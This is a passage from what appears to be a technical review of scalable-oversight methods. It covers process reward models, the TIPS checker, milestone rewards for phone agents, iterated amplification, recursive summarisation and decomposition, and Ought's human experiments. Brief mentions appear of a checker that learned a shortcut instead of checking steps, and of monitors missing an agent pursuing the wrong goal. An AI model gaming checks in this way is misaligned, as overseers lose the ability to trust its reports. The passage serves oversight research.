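| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Monte Carlo labels worked best on grade-school problems, where a completer usually succeeds from a correct step and the final answer is a fairly good guide to the reasoning. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54.4% of flawless solutions. Many correct steps in the hard training problems may have had no successful continuation, which would explain the low rate. The PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4% of the flawless solutions but missed most of the errors. The PRM trained on human labels did best on the olympiad problems, although people had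 labelled only solutions to MATH problems.

The difference was largest for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels found the error in 3.8% of these cases, averaged over the four groups, while the PRM trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. The first PRM would give almost no help to an overseer trying to catch plausible solutions with bad reasoning.

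Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They then used the same filter with a larger dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 73.5. The judge scored 61.2 when prompted to check the ProcessBench solutions.

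So a small PRM was better at finding errors than the model that had helped to label its training data. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, where the overseer is supposed to be weaker than the system. But the training data also depended on known answers, which were needed to produce the Monte Carlo labels. The filter used those labels to remove some of the judge's mistakes. The PRM in the table, which learned from the judge's labels without this filter, scored 46.5, well below the judge.

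Agreement between two sources is useful only if they make different mistakes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it criticises. If a mistake comes from missing knowledge, the model can't supply that knowledge by thinking again. Test results and other tool outputs can, but only in fields where such tools exist.

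Some researchers get step labels from tools that check the work automatically. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describe FoVer, which uses Z3, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, and Isabelle, which checks formal proofs. For computer code, CodePRM runs the program and uses the results. These labels don't depend on anyone's ability to follow the argument, but somebody still has to express the problem in a form the tool can check. ActPRM still asks people for labels, but only when the automatic signals are uncertain.

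### Step checking learned from final answers

Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that an outcome reward model learned to detect wrong steps without being trained on step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method based on this side effect, called TIPS.

The model being trained is a checker. It reads a problem and a finished solution, writes its own reasoning, then labels each step and gives a verdict on the final answer. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step labels do not affect the reward.

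For each solution, the researchers sample a group of such responses and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. If six of eight verdicts are right, the average is 0.75, so a response with a right verdict gets +0.25 and one with a wrong verdict gets −0.75. Training makes everything in a response, including its reasoning and step labels, more likely if this number is positive. Careful checking of the steps therefore becomes more common if it tends to produce right verdicts.

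Fan and colleagues trained checkers with 4 billion parameters on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. The scores below are from their comparison on ProcessBench. The third row shows the second model before training, and the prompted models were not trained as checkers.

| Checker | Source of training labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None (prompted) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
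| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final answers | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None (prompted) | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None (prompted) | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None (prompted) | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and model judge | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The checker trained with TIPS gained 24.9 points without any step labels and scored higher than the best PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained. The models in the table differ in age and size, so their scores are not a fair test of human labels. It is more informative to compare the same model before and after training, or to compare TIPS with two earlier methods that also use only final answers. Those methods scored 45.3 and 41.5 with a related 4-billion-parameter model and about 60 times as many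 solutions as TIPS. TIPS raised that model's score from 63.8 to 77.7.

The improvement seems to depend on the model writing out its reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the model give its labels immediately, training raised its score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning. They also trained a copy of the model to solve problems instead of checking solutions. The copy improved on one of two competition tests but got no better at finding errors, so TIPS is unlikely to work simply by improving the model's mathematics.

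The paper also gives a theoretical reason, in terms of information measured in bits. Let *D* be whether the solution's final answer is correct, **Y** the true labels of its steps, *R* what the model represents before it starts to reason, and *Z* the reasoning it writes. Then

I(*Z*; **Y** | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*P*ₑ) − H(*D* | **Y**, *R*)

The left side measures how much the written reasoning reveals about the steps, beyond what *R* already contains. The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the verdict before any reasoning. The second is the uncertainty that comes from wrong verdicts, which occur at a rate of *P*ₑ. The third is the uncertainty that would remain in the outcome even if all the step labels were known.

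Suppose that the verdict is equally likely to go either way before reasoning (1 bit of uncertainty), that the trained checker is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and that the step labels almost settle the outcome (0.1 bits remain). The reasoning must then carry at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If the step labels instead leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the guarantee shrinks to 0.03 bits. Since *D* has only two values, the bound cannot exceed one bit. One bit can be enough to tell whether a solution contains an error, but not which of ten steps is wrong. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the trained models locate errors well, although they do in experiments.

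The method can fail, as it did in one experiment where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at judging final answers, but its score for finding errors peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without properly checking the steps. A version of the same model that had first been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved at both. The researchers suggest stopping training when accuracy on final answers levels off and responses start to get shorter, both of which an overseer can observe without step labels.

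Locating an error is also easier than explaining it. Two doctoral-level annotators examined 60 cases from the 4-billion-parameter model that scored 77.7. The model correctly located the first error in 47 cases and accurately explained it in 38 of those. In the other nine, its explanation would have misled anyone who relied on it about what was wrong with the step.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. In its tests on ProcessBench, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low, and the best result came from a PRM with large-scale step supervision. TIPS shows that there are exceptions, at least for models that can already check steps to some extent. Its 4-billion-parameter models scored above 60 before training, so training strengthened an existing ability, and it still required knowing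 which final answers were correct.

### Tasks without clear steps

In mathematics, a line of a derivation either follows from the previous ones or doesn't. In other fields, researchers first have to decide what counts as a step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues' survey includes PRMs that score single lines of code and others that score fragments of words in a translation. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey, lists tests of error-finding outside mathematics, such as BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers logical reasoning, and MR-Ben, which covers seven fields including medicine and biology.

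AI agents raise a harder problem, because an action, such as opening the wrong menu on a phone, can be valid and still achieve nothing. A run may also fail without any wrong step, if the agent never did something necessary or stopped before it had enough evidence.

This weakens the connection between steps and outcomes that TIPS relies on. Fan and colleagues also tried the method on AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong response in an agent's run. The thinking model that had gained 24.9 points in mathematics improved from 43.7% to 49.1%. A larger model improved from 41.5% to 46.0% on average but fell 3.2 points on one of the four task groups, questions that require combining several documents.

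In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) avoid judging every action. Their agents operate Android phones by looking at screenshots and tapping or swiping. When a run succeeds, a language model lists the run's milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If the agent later finds a better way to do the task, the model revises the list.

During training, a program compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list and counts a match if their meanings are close enough. Milestones must be reached in order. In a successful run, only actions that match a milestone earn the milestone reward, so detours earn nothing extra. In a failed run, every step earns a share equal to the proportion of milestones reached, and matching actions earn a bonus. A failed run that reached two of four milestones would earn 0.5 per step plus two bonuses. As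 training continues, the weight shifts from these rewards to success at the whole task.

On AndroidWorld, a test of everyday phone tasks, training with milestones raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent from 32.8% to 44.0%. Rewarding only the outcome gave 39.7%, and having a model score each step gave 36.2%. Of the 21 hardest tasks, the agent completed three before training, two with outcome rewards and four with milestones, so the evidence for long tasks is thin.

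Milestones are easier to check than a model's opinion of each action, but they don't establish that an action was right. They record what happened in successful runs, so success has to be identified first, which these experiments did with a fixed test of the result. If the agent never completes a task, there is no run to extract milestones from. Matching milestones also means comparing descriptions of actions, so it can reward an action that sounds right but was useless at that point. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* adds that success with steps that can be checked locally does not show that a PRM would notice an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long run.

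### How far the labels reach

Monte Carlo labels, TIPS and milestones let an overseer supervise reasoning they could not follow, if they can recognise a correct result. This is possible in much of mathematics and programming, but not for the people in Cotra's example, who want sound medical advice from a model that knows more than they do. They have no answer key, and waiting to see what happens to patients would be slow and dangerous. A model judge could label the steps of the advice, but the people would then have to trust the judge on the points they can't check. Formal tools do not require this trust, but few medical arguments can be translated into a form they accept.

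A trained checker needs no answer key, so a developer can train it on problems with known answers and may be able to use it on problems without them. Some of this transfer clearly happens in mathematics. The best TIPS model learned from high-school competition problems and scored 80.0 on the harder Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, only 7.7 points below its score on MATH. The score of the PRM trained on PRM800K dropped 18.3 points, from 62.6 to 44.3. But people labelled the ProcessBench solutions, so these scores measure transfer only to problems on which people can still find the errors.

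## How subquestion decomposition works

Most automatic sources of step labels work only where someone can recognise a correct result. Subquestion decomposition still relies on human judgement, but makes each judgement smaller. It depends on the factored cognition hypothesis that people or models can solve hard problems by doing many small pieces of work, without any of them needing to see more than their own piece.

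*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An overseer could ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and maintenance splits into categories that someone can estimate from comparable projects. The person making one of these estimates doesn't need an opinion about the two designs, but recomposing the answers takes both arithmetic and value judgements, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones.

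The strict form of the hypothesis is that a tree of such pieces can reach the answer without anyone looking at the whole problem. Ought tested this in experiments with people working on isolated pieces. Christiano and colleagues assume only that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than a single copy. The collaboration can be very inefficient, and a 10% improvement is enough, because training can build on it. They point out that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model have no conflicting interests to manage.

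The weaker assumption still has to hold again at every level of difficulty. If subanswers stop helping at some point, progress stops there too.

### Iterated amplification

Subquestion trees grow quickly. If every question has three subquestions and the tree is ten levels deep, it has 59,049 leaves, which is far too many to work through for each answer. Iterated amplification trains a model to give the tree's answer without building the tree. With an overseer H and a model X, it works as follows:

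1. H reads a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. X answers the subquestion.
3. H asks more subquestions in the same way, then uses the subanswers to answer the original question.
4. X learns to predict H's answer from the original question alone.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved X.

Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the overseer working with copies of the model. If training ran in separate rounds, the model after each round would satisfy

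Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ)

At first X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to help answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn.

One of the tasks in the paper shows how much work this saves. The model gets a table that assigns each of 64 items a successor, and no two items share a successor. It must find which item you reach from x after 32 steps through the table. H first asks which item you reach after 16 steps, then which item you reach from there after another 16. The full tree has two questions about 16 steps, four about 8, eight about 4, sixteen about 2 and 32 table lookups, or 62 subquestions. Once X can answer questions about 16 steps directly, H needs only two subquestions. Once X has learned from H's answers, a question about 32 steps takes a single call to X.

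H only has to know how to combine two 16-step answers into a 32-step answer, not how to judge whether the 32-step answer is right. H relies on X for the 16-step answers because X learned them from an overseer who combined 8-step answers, and so on down to single lookups. But if X's 16-step answers are wrong, H will combine them correctly and X will then learn the result. In the experiments, H could return a question mark when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, which catches some of these errors.

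The method resembles AlphaZero, a system for board games in which a search finds better moves than the neural network would alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. Unlike a board game, whose rules determine who won, iterated amplification has no external measure of success. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H chooses subquestions and combines the subanswers.

A person would need too much time to split every training question, even by one level. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model to imitate H's choices, and X learns from the answers this model produces. They expect the second model to need far fewer examples than X, since it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

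Training also discards the tree of subquestions. The finished model answers in one go, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it may solve the task in a completely different way from the overseer. They consider this an advantage, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The disadvantage is that an overseer can use the subquestions to see where the training answers came from, but not to see how the finished model reaches a new answer.

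### Five tasks with a program as the overseer

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. A hard-coded program replaced the human overseer and split each question by a fixed rule. The program could also ask for single facts, such as one entry in a table, and always received correct answers.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
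| Permutation powering | Which item follows x after k steps? | Take half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Evaluate the two others, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask from there | 20,000 |
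| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, then ask from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of all values matching a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the totals | 10,000 |

The baseline was ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on correct answers. Both methods started with small problems and moved to larger ones as accuracy improved. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown" in training steps and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed no correct answers for the questions themselves, only between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split them, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

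This tested whether the training is stable. X learns from answers that depend on its own earlier answers, so its mistakes could have accumulated until the training failed. That did not happen, although accuracy was slightly lower for questions that needed more levels of splitting.

The shortest-path task also shows that a subquestion need not be simpler than its parent. To find the first point on the way from x to y, the program asks X that same question. It then compares X's answer with another candidate, which may be a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer to y. A tree built this way would never end, but training still works because each comparison gives a slightly better answer than X gave before.

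Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The program's rules were correct by design, and every subanswer was either right or wrong. The training questions also covered every subquestion the program would generate. For a real task, the designer would have to ensure this coverage, since X can't help with a kind of subquestion it was never trained on.

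### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied decomposition to novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and the process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries on the next level, and the final summary was usually two levels above those.

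The tree was fixed, so the model never had to decide what to ask. One model did every task in the tree, and each task was to summarise a text. The model also read its summaries of earlier parts of the book, as many as would fit, so the pieces were not completely isolated.

Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which they used to train the summariser. Each summary received its own reward, which did not depend on how useful a passage summary was further up the tree.

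Labellers compared summaries at the bottom of the tree with the book's text, but compared higher ones only with the summaries the model had been given as input. If a passage summary wrongly reported a death, a higher summary that repeated the error would count as accurate, and one that left out the death might lose marks for missing something important. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the original text where necessary, which might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They decided against it because their models could not read enough text at once and because it would have complicated the labellers' work.

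To evaluate the final summaries, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others on a scale from 1 to 7. Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average and writing the summary took another hour. Together, these took over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree.

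More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, however, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

The ratings for summaries of whole books were also clearly lower than those for any of the separate tasks in the tree, so an overseer who saw only the task ratings would have overestimated the quality of the final summaries. Wu and colleagues could measure this difference only because some people had read the books, which decomposition was meant to make unnecessary.

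Wu and colleagues attribute some errors to lost context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Dividing the book differently might have prevented this error. It would help less with a theme such as a resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor to include in its chapter's summary. The book's summary would then miss the theme even though every chapter summary was accurate.

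The researchers also tried adding a question about the book to every task in the tree and asking the model for either an answer or a summary of the relevant information. In their own assessment of 100 questions, the final text answered 29 correctly, compared with 10 when the model summarised without knowing the question. This small test suggests that knowing the larger question can improve work on a subtask. Factored decomposition gives up this benefit to isolate the subanswers.

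Isolation is also incomplete because a model keeps what it learned in training. The researchers gave the model a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, including Voldemort's, but it still summarised "you-know-who" as Voldemort.

Training on more of the tree did not help. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on all levels. The last model trained on the full tree was worse than its predecessor, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. Poor summaries lower in the tree may have contributed by making higher ones hard to judge, since labellers agreed with each other less when the input was less coherent.

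Unlike in iterated amplification, Wu and colleagues kept using the tree after training, rather than training a model to summarize a whole book directly. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can follow it down the tree and often find the passage it came from.

### Debugging a decomposition

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used this ability to trace errors to improve the decomposition itself. They worked at Ought on questions that Elicit's users needed answered about research papers. In their method, a developer writes a simple program that divides the task among several calls to a language model, then runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks for the call that failed. They then split that call further, give it more context or rewrite its instructions, and run the program again.

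Such a program may make thousands of calls, so the team built a tool called ICE to record them. It displays the calls as a tree and lets the developer open any call to see its input and output. For example, if the program describes a placebo incorrectly, the developer can see whether it chose the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

For every task, the developers started with the program that Elicit already used. One model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance, and another answered the question from the top paragraph. The results below are for examples the developers had not used while improving the programs.

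| Task | Test cases | Starting program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER (questions about language-processing papers) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

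For the first task, the starting program got 14 trials wrong. The developers found that it had missed the placebo in all of them because it had not selected the passage that described the placebo most clearly. They wrote a new program with two branches. One branch followed their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, describing each one and asking whether any had received a placebo. The other asked the model about every paragraph separately and combined the answers.

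Accuracy rose to 98%, but the record of calls showed that almost all of the improvement came from the second branch. Whenever the first branch identified a group that seemed to have received a placebo, it also found that participants might have been able to tell, so it returned an unclear result. Someone who read only the program would probably have credited the first branch, because it resembled human reasoning. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, classifying two fewer trials correctly than the best program, although it gave a correct description of only 10% of the placebos.

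Lost context caused errors here too. A selected paragraph might mention a group of patients but not which trial they were in. Reppert and colleagues tried having a model add the missing context to each paragraph in square brackets. With these additions, the program's accuracy rose from 55% to 65% for identifying experiments, but fell from 78% to 75% for groups and from 61% to 54% for adherence to treatment. The added text made some paragraphs clearer but made others confusing when they had already made sense on their own.

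To test whether the improvements carried over to another field, the developers applied the methods that had worked for medical trials to 100 questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions about language-processing papers. They did not adapt the decomposition. A better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding worked examples from QASPER to the instructions for the answering step raised it to 69%.

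This increase of 31 points came from improving the paragraph-selection and answering stages that the starting program already had, so it does not measure the benefit of decomposition over answering in one step. The placebo tasks do include that comparison. When the researchers put the paper into one prompt, the model classified 69% of trials correctly and described 30% of the placebos, compared with 98% and 65% for the best program. But this was a 2022 model that made poor use of long texts, and Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions helped mostly by compensating for this.

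The developers also knew the correct answers while they supervised the program's design, and used them to choose which runs to examine. An overseer without those answers could open the same record of calls, but would first have to notice that something was wrong.

### Models that call themselves on parts of a long input

Newer models can process a whole research paper at once, but their performance still drops as the input grows, and some inputs are too long for them. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model divide such inputs itself. The input sits in a programming environment, and the main model receives only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model writes code that examines parts of the text, calls a language model on them and stores the answers. It then receives shortened printouts of the results, writes more code if necessary,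 and returns an answer.

Placing the calls in code allows much larger decompositions, because a model that has to write out every subquestion can manage only a few, while a short loop can send thousands of passages to separate calls.

The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the main model, which could read 272,000 tokens at once, and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. CodeQA contains questions about collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying almost every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of entries. At depth 1, the main model can call an ordinary model, while at greater depths the called models can split their parts further.

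| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code but no calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Much of the improvement did not depend on decomposing the task into calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents did not fit in its context window. Letting it access them through code raised the score to 88.0, and calls added only another 3.3 points. OpenCode, an existing coding agent, scored 94.0 when the researchers stored the documents in a file for it. Calls helped much more on OOLONG, where the model had to understand nearly every entry. Without calls, a program has to classify entries by rough methods such as keyword search.

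More levels did not always help. The score on OOLONG-Pairs rose with every level, although the test has only 20 questions. But with Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. This model often made errors in its code, and letting the called models write code too created more chances for errors.

How the model splits the task also matters. On a test of long reasoning problems made of connected parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with recursive calls. But with recursive calls its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers gave the model explicit advice on how to decompose the problems, these scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, and its overall score rose to 65.6%. So a good decomposition could help the model in these subjects, but it didn't reliably find one on its own.

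Other researchers have built the calls into the way a model generates text. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can pause its current context and open a new one that starts with only a subquestion. The new context can open others in the same way, and when it finishes, its answer goes back to the context that opened it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design and describes the contexts as a stack, with the model reading only the top one. This is factored decomposition as long as the model does not copy the original question into the subquestion. The design keeps each context short, but the context that receives an answer does not contain the reasoning behind it and so cannot be used to check that reasoning.

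Zhang, Kraska and Khattab report accuracy and cost. Their results are evidence of greater capability, but they do not establish whether a person could use the record of calls to tell right answers from wrong ones. The record could make part of the checking easier. If 3,000 calls each classify one entry and a line of code counts the results, an overseer can verify the count exactly and check a sample of the classifications. But someone has to choose what to check, and there can be many calls. Qwen3-Coder made thousands even for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

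How these researchers trained models to decompose also differs from what Ought had in mind. They collected 2,250 attempts by Qwen3-Coder, removed those that scored zero or ended after one turn, and trained a smaller model to imitate the rest. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Both methods are outcome supervision, so they strengthen whatever decomposition leads to good scores, whether or not a person could follow it.

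## What happened when people worked on isolated pieces

Language models did most of the isolated work in the systems described so far, while people wrote the decompositions or judged the results. To test the factored cognition hypothesis, Ought also ran experiments in which people did the isolated work. These experiments used no machine learning, so a failure could not be due to a weak model.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

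From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers took ten-minute turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take both an idea and working code to solve. One of the simpler problems asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem. Each later player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the code and a shared document with notes. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could verify.

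A good handover leaves the next player a task that makes sense on its own. In the problem about sums, a player might decide to count the ways to write n with no part larger than k, and call this number p(n, k). Either no part equals k, or at least one does, and removing that part leaves a sum for n − k. This gives

p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k)

The answer to the puzzle is p(100, 99), because a limit of 99 excludes only 100 by itself. Given suitable starting values, the next player could program this formula without reading the puzzle.

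The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four, working for a combined 48 hours. The organisers estimated that one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 48 hours amounted to 288 ten-minute turns, or an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. Many relays therefore stopped before they had used as much time as one person might need, so four solutions in 40 isn't a fair success rate.

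The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. Their program kept a record of which digits a number contained, and one faulty line marked the first digit as absent. The error was still there when the last player finished. The organisers thought it probably contributed to the failure, and that the code was too complex for anyone to find the error in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts ended with an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. Players solved a third, Prize Strings, in three attempts by building quickly on each other's work.

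Players also had to spend time on handovers. They began to mark their notes with square brackets and strikethrough to show later players what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy the notes and list next steps. One participant recalled receiving ten pages of notes without a clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. The same participant made most progress on specific tasks that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

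The organisers concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on Project Euler problems. They wrote "probably" because they had not compared the two rigorously. They did not conclude that relays in general are much less efficient, because players might learn to divide problems and coordinate better. One of the organisers later added that the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

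The relay also tested only part of the factored cognition hypothesis. It limited each person's time, but players could still read the original problem, and they worked in a chain instead of a tree. In 2019 Ought ran experiments with software called Mosaic, in which each person saw only one subtask in the tree. The relay's organisers said their setup would be less relevant if this kind of decomposition proved important.

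### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces after someone else had divided it. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and wrote an argument for it either way. A second expert read the review and added quotations that counted against each step.

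Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert placed subclaims between the root claim and the quotations, which produced 4.2 steps on average. In one step, a judge assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely this made the root claim. In each of the other steps, a judge saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true.

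The judges had not read the review and saw one step without the others, whereas in most work on AI debate a judge reads the entire exchange before deciding. Ought accepted a root claim only if the judges accepted every step.

At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, the researchers checked whether a chosen percentile exceeded a threshold. For example, four judges might give a step 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%, with the threshold at 50%. The step passes if the researchers use the 25th percentile, which is 55%, but fails if they use the 1st percentile, which is just above 40%. If the step fails, the root claim fails too.

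The experts wrote 51 trees, and the researchers analysed the 49 that had enough judgements for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgements: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Without evidence, they did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

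In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly.

| Depth | What judges could see | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Root claim only | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Root claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of an argument with subclaims | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

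At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected the other 14 true claims. Rejecting true claims was the better kind of error, because Ought cared most about not accepting false ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, and the judges got nine more of the 49 trees right than that.

Even this overstates how well the method would do on new arguments, because the researchers chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. In the first row of the table, judges at depth 0 had nothing to go on, but the fitted settings still gave perfect precision by accepting two claims that happened to be true.

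With other settings, the same judgements at depth 2 gave quite different results:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Taking the median judgement with a threshold of 75% was no more accurate than the depth-0 result. The fitted settings for depth 2 used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, which comes close to giving every judge a veto. A tree had about 32 judgements on average. If each judge of a true claim had a 3% chance of giving a very low estimate, at least one would do so for 62% of true claims. The actual share of true claims rejected was 58%. A rule like this also becomes stricter as more people judge a tree, and the researchers had not kept the number of judges constant.

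The results did not establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1. Across all trees, the method classified 34 of 49 correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text, up to 600 characters compared with 400. Ought called the difference between depths one of the most interesting questions for further work.

There is better evidence that judges could find some bad steps. For each step, the researchers took the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates. The lowest of these values in a tree was below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false claims and one of the 24 with true claims. But judges disagreed widely about individual steps and tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

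### Missing evidence and missing context

To find out why the method failed, the researchers examined the errors it made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. By their count, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, which is one more error than its accuracy of 0.59 implies.

For eight of the nine false claims, judges overlooked that some key evidence was missing. One root claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading. These subclaims seem to support the root claim, but none establishes that the political statement was what the reviewer wanted people to see, which was in fact the film's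 artistic treatment of history.

The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and a quotation can't show that a piece of evidence is missing. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words. The researchers also thought individual steps were too complex in eight of the nine cases and suggested dividing them further.

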